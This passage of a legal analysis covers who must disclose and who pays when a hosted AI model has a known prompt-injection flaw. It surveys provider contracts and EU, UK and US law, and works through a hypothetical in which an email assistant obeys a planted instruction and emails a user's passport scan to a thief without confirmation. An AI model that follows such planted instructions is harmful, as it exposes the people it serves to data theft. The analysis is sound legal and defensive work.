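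Preview versions come with even less protection. Google Cloud limits its liability for them to at most $25,000 and gives no indemnity. OpenAI also excludes its beta services from indemnities.

### What the builder has to do

Anthropic's customers must judge whether the model's answers suit their purpose and whether a person should review them, and must tell users to check factual statements before relying on them. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), a builder is "solely responsible" for what an agent does, the systems it can reach and its supervision. The builder also chooses the safety settings and may not automatically bypass a request for human confirmation.

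These duties make sense for tools and permissions, which the builder controls. But Google's wording also makes the builder responsible for an agent's actions whatever their cause, including a weakness in Gemini that only Google could repair.

All three companies restrict reverse engineering of their services, and Google and OpenAI also forbid customers from bypassing safety measures. A builder who wants to test a model thoroughly for prompt injection may therefore need permission, even though the contract makes the builder responsible for the results.

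The contracts require notice of some events, but not of flaws in the model. Anthropic's customers must promptly report a compromised account. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to email customers if an update materially reduced what a service could do. A builder might therefore learn that a fix had removed a feature without ever learning about the flaw.

OpenAI (2025) promises in its data processing addendum to report personal data breaches without undue delay. It defines these as security failures that expose customers' personal data while OpenAI, or a company working for it, is processing the data. The promise therefore does not cover a flaw that nobody has exploited.

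A provider could promise more. Google Cloud promises reasonable security patches for the current and two previous releases of its "Premium Software", which customers install on their own systems. Changing a model's behaviour is harder than patching code, but a provider could promise to tell customers about known flaws without promising to fix them. OpenAI's order forms take priority over its standard agreement, so a large customer could try to add such a promise there. A small builder who accepts the terms online has little chance to negotiate.

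### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those offered through an API, which the Act's introduction lists as one way of putting a model on the market. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply.

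Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to give builders documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A builder could argue that a repeatable way to hijack the model is a limitation, and that a provider that accepts the behaviour as permanent therefore has to describe it.

The provider could reply that a general warning about prompt injection is enough. An annex to the Act lists what the documentation must contain at a minimum, such as acceptable uses, input formats and technical instructions for integration, but it does not include known vulnerabilities or attack success rates. The Act also protects trade secrets. The builder's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the wording does not clearly require the provider to send a notice each time someone reports a new attack.

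Builders can also request further information under a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories undertake to answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the builder needs the information to understand the model or comply with the EU AI Act. A builder could ask how often the model follows planted instructions without the provider's own product safeguards. If the provider refused to answer, the builder could complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

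The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must test such a model against attacks, protect it from cyberattack and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

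Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a large leak might qualify, though the Act does not specify how large it has to be. Any report goes to the authorities, and the provider does not have to send it to the thousands of builders whose applications might have the same weakness.

The Act also requires written agreements between the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and their suppliers. These agreements must cover the information and technical help the maker needs. An ordinary email assistant would not normally count as high-risk. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, but the proposal did not remove the documentation duty in Article 53.

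### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, applies to products that contain software. It covers an email assistant that people install on their phones, but generally not one that exists only as a website.

The hosted model behind the assistant is harder to classify. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the product needs it and the manufacturer either designed the software or took responsibility for its development. Processing that Microsoft runs on its own servers for its own app might meet that test, but a general-purpose model that another company designed for thousands of customers does not obviously meet it.

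Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The manufacturer must send all three to a national cyber security team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and must also inform affected users.

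The duty to notify applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A researcher's demonstration is not enough, so a provider that turns down a report based only on a demonstration does not have to notify anyone under this rule, even if the Act covers its product.

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to the component's maker and deal with it in its own product. The manufacturer must share any fix it has written. The rule requires builders to inform suppliers, but a builder using a hosted model mostly needs information from its supplier.

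If a court treated the hosted model as a component, the builder could not avoid the second duty by saying the provider was responsible. The builder would have to reduce the risk by other means, such as asking for confirmation before the assistant sends a file. If the builder had downloaded an open-weight model and included it in the app, the component rule would apply much more clearly.

### The new Product Liability Directive

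Under product liability law, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software, including software that people use over a network. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

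The directive allows claims against the makers of defective components as well as the maker of the finished product. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to work, so a hosted model could well count. If both makers are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Neither can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to that person, and neither owes less because a criminal's attack contributed to the harm.

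A company can normally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. A provider that had already declined a report of the defect would find that hard to show. It could still argue that the fault lay in the design of the builder's application, a separate defence for component makers.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Copying data neither destroys nor corrupts it, so a leak alone is not covered. The directive's introduction also states that an invasion of privacy does not create liability by itself, and businesses cannot claim at all. Most victims of a hijacked email assistant would therefore need to rely on data protection law.

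Many AI products that were on sale before the directive's start date in December 2026 change constantly. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so courts will have to decide whether replacing the model behind an old assistant counts as a substantial modification.

### Britain and the ETSI standard

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on it, and later a European standard, EN 304 223. The code and the standard both assign duties by role. A "developer" creates or adapts a model or a system, and a "system operator" puts it into use. The provider of a hosted model is a developer, while the maker of an email assistant is probably both a developer and a system operator.

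| Role | Main duties when a flaw appears |
|---|---|
| Developer | Provide security updates where possible, tell system operators about them, and plan for risks that no update can remove |
| System operator | Pass updates on to users and explain the system's limitations and likely failures |
| Both | Publish a policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities |

These duties come closer to what a builder needs than any of the contracts do, because they connect the developer's work on a flaw with the people who depend on that work. The standard also allows for flaws that have no patch. Neither the code nor the standard is law, but either becomes binding if a customer includes it in a contract, and a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful company does.

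British data protection law has the same basic rules on breaches as the EU's, but product liability law differs more. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods, and it is doubtful whether a model reached over an API qualifies. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began a review of product liability in 2025.

### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mainly covers catastrophic risks, physical harm after a model escapes control or someone steals its parameters, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so a stolen passport scan would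 fall far short of it.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter period of 72 hours, but it too is aimed at the most serious dangers. Neither law requires a provider to warn builders about an ordinary prompt injection.

Older state laws on data breaches are more relevant to an email assistant. Every state requires companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. In California, the business has 30 days to do so, and a leaked name and passport number are enough to trigger the duty. A company that holds data for another must inform the data's owner.

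Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have made commitments under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. An auditor could ask how a provider handles reports from researchers, but these steps give builders no right to information.

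None of the several AI bills before Congress had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the three main proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on the final wording, this liability might cover an assistant that obeys a thief. ConductAtlas describes another proposal, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of what developers disclose about their models.

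### A leak after a declined report

Suppose a small German company launches an email assistant as a phone app in January 2027, built on an American provider's model. In February a researcher shows the provider that a certain kind of planted instruction makes the model send out private files. The provider replies that prompt injection is a known limitation and closes the report. In May a thief uses the same method on a woman who has the app. The assistant finds a scan of her passport and emails it to the thief without asking her, and she sues.

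The duties to inform would look like this:

| Who | Whom to tell | When | How clear the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Builders | After the February report | Unsettled; depends on what counts as a "limitation" under the AI Act |
| Provider | The builder | Without undue delay after learning of a breach of data it processes | Clear in principle, but the provider may not see this leak as its own breach |
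| Builder | The data protection authority | Within 72 hours of learning of the leak | Clear |
| Builder | The woman | Without undue delay | Clear if the risk to her is high, as it probably is with a passport |
| Builder | The national cyber security team and ENISA | Within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation | Likely, if the weakness is in the app and not only in the hosted model |
| Provider | The AI Office | Without undue delay | Doubtful for a single victim |

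The provider's duty to the builder after the leak is not certain. The woman's email passed through the provider's servers, but the builder's software sent the passport. The provider might see only a normal tool call and not know about the leak.

The woman's best claim is against the builder under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The builder decided how the assistant would use her data, so it had to protect it with appropriate security. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the organisation responsible for the data has to prove its security was appropriate. It also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, so she may be able to claim before anyone misuses her passport.

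The builder could point out that a successful attack does not prove poor security. But people had warned about prompt injection for years, and the builder let the assistant read strangers' emails, search private files and send messages without confirmation. The provider's refusal to repair the model would not excuse that design. The builder's position would be much stronger if the app had shown her the recipient and the attachment, and she had approved the message.

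She could also sue the provider, and the limits on damages in its contract would not bind her because she never signed it. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data for another is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the other company's instructions. Its duties include keeping the data appropriately secure, given the cost and the available technology. The provider's liability could therefore depend heavily on how the thief hid the instruction. If the thief used tag characters, the provider could easily have deleted them, and the least-cost-avoider argument is strongest in that case. If the instruction was in ordinary German, the provider could show that no complete repair existed, and a court would have to decide whether the provider should have done more to reduce the attack's success rate or warn its customers.

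The Product Liability Directive would help her only if the theft caused a type of damage it covers, such as a diagnosed anxiety disorder. She could then claim against the builder, and probably against the provider as the maker of a component, without proving that either was careless.

The contract matters most when the builder and the provider divide the cost. Suppose the same attack hit 2,000 customers and a court ordered the builder to pay each €500, or €1 million in total. If the builder had paid the provider €2,000 a month, a liability limit of twelve months' fees would let it recover at most €24,000, or 2.4 per cent of its loss. Google's six-month limit would halve that. The provider could also avoid paying anything if it successfully argued that compensation owed to customers is an indirect loss, which all three contracts exclude.

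The February report gives the builder a way to challenge the limit on liability. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifted that limit for gross negligence, and a provider is easier to accuse of gross negligence if it ignored a clear warning than if it knew nothing. But the builder would have to show an extreme lack of care. A provider that had good reasons to decide the flaw had no complete fix would probably not meet that standard, but one that left an inexpensive filter unused for months might.

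If the woman won against the provider instead, the provider could ask the builder to pay under the indemnity in their contract. The GDPR lets a company that has paid the full compensation recover the other company's share, which depends on how responsible each was. It is uncertain whether a court would let a standard contract shift the whole amount to the builder when the provider's own breach of the law contributed to the leak.

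She could count on fewer remedies in California. The state's privacy law sets damages at roughly $100 to $800 per person for some breaches caused by poor security, but it exempts many small companies. A negligence claim might also fail, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss.

A claim against the model's supplier is possible but largely untested. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims over a teenager's death to proceed against both the maker of a chatbot app and Google, as an alleged component supplier (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

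In either place, much would depend on whether the woman's lawyers knew about the February report. The researcher might have published it after the provider closed the case, or might have signed a non-disclosure agreement. In product liability cases, the new directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. A claim about privacy alone would instead depend on national rules of evidence, which vary between member states.
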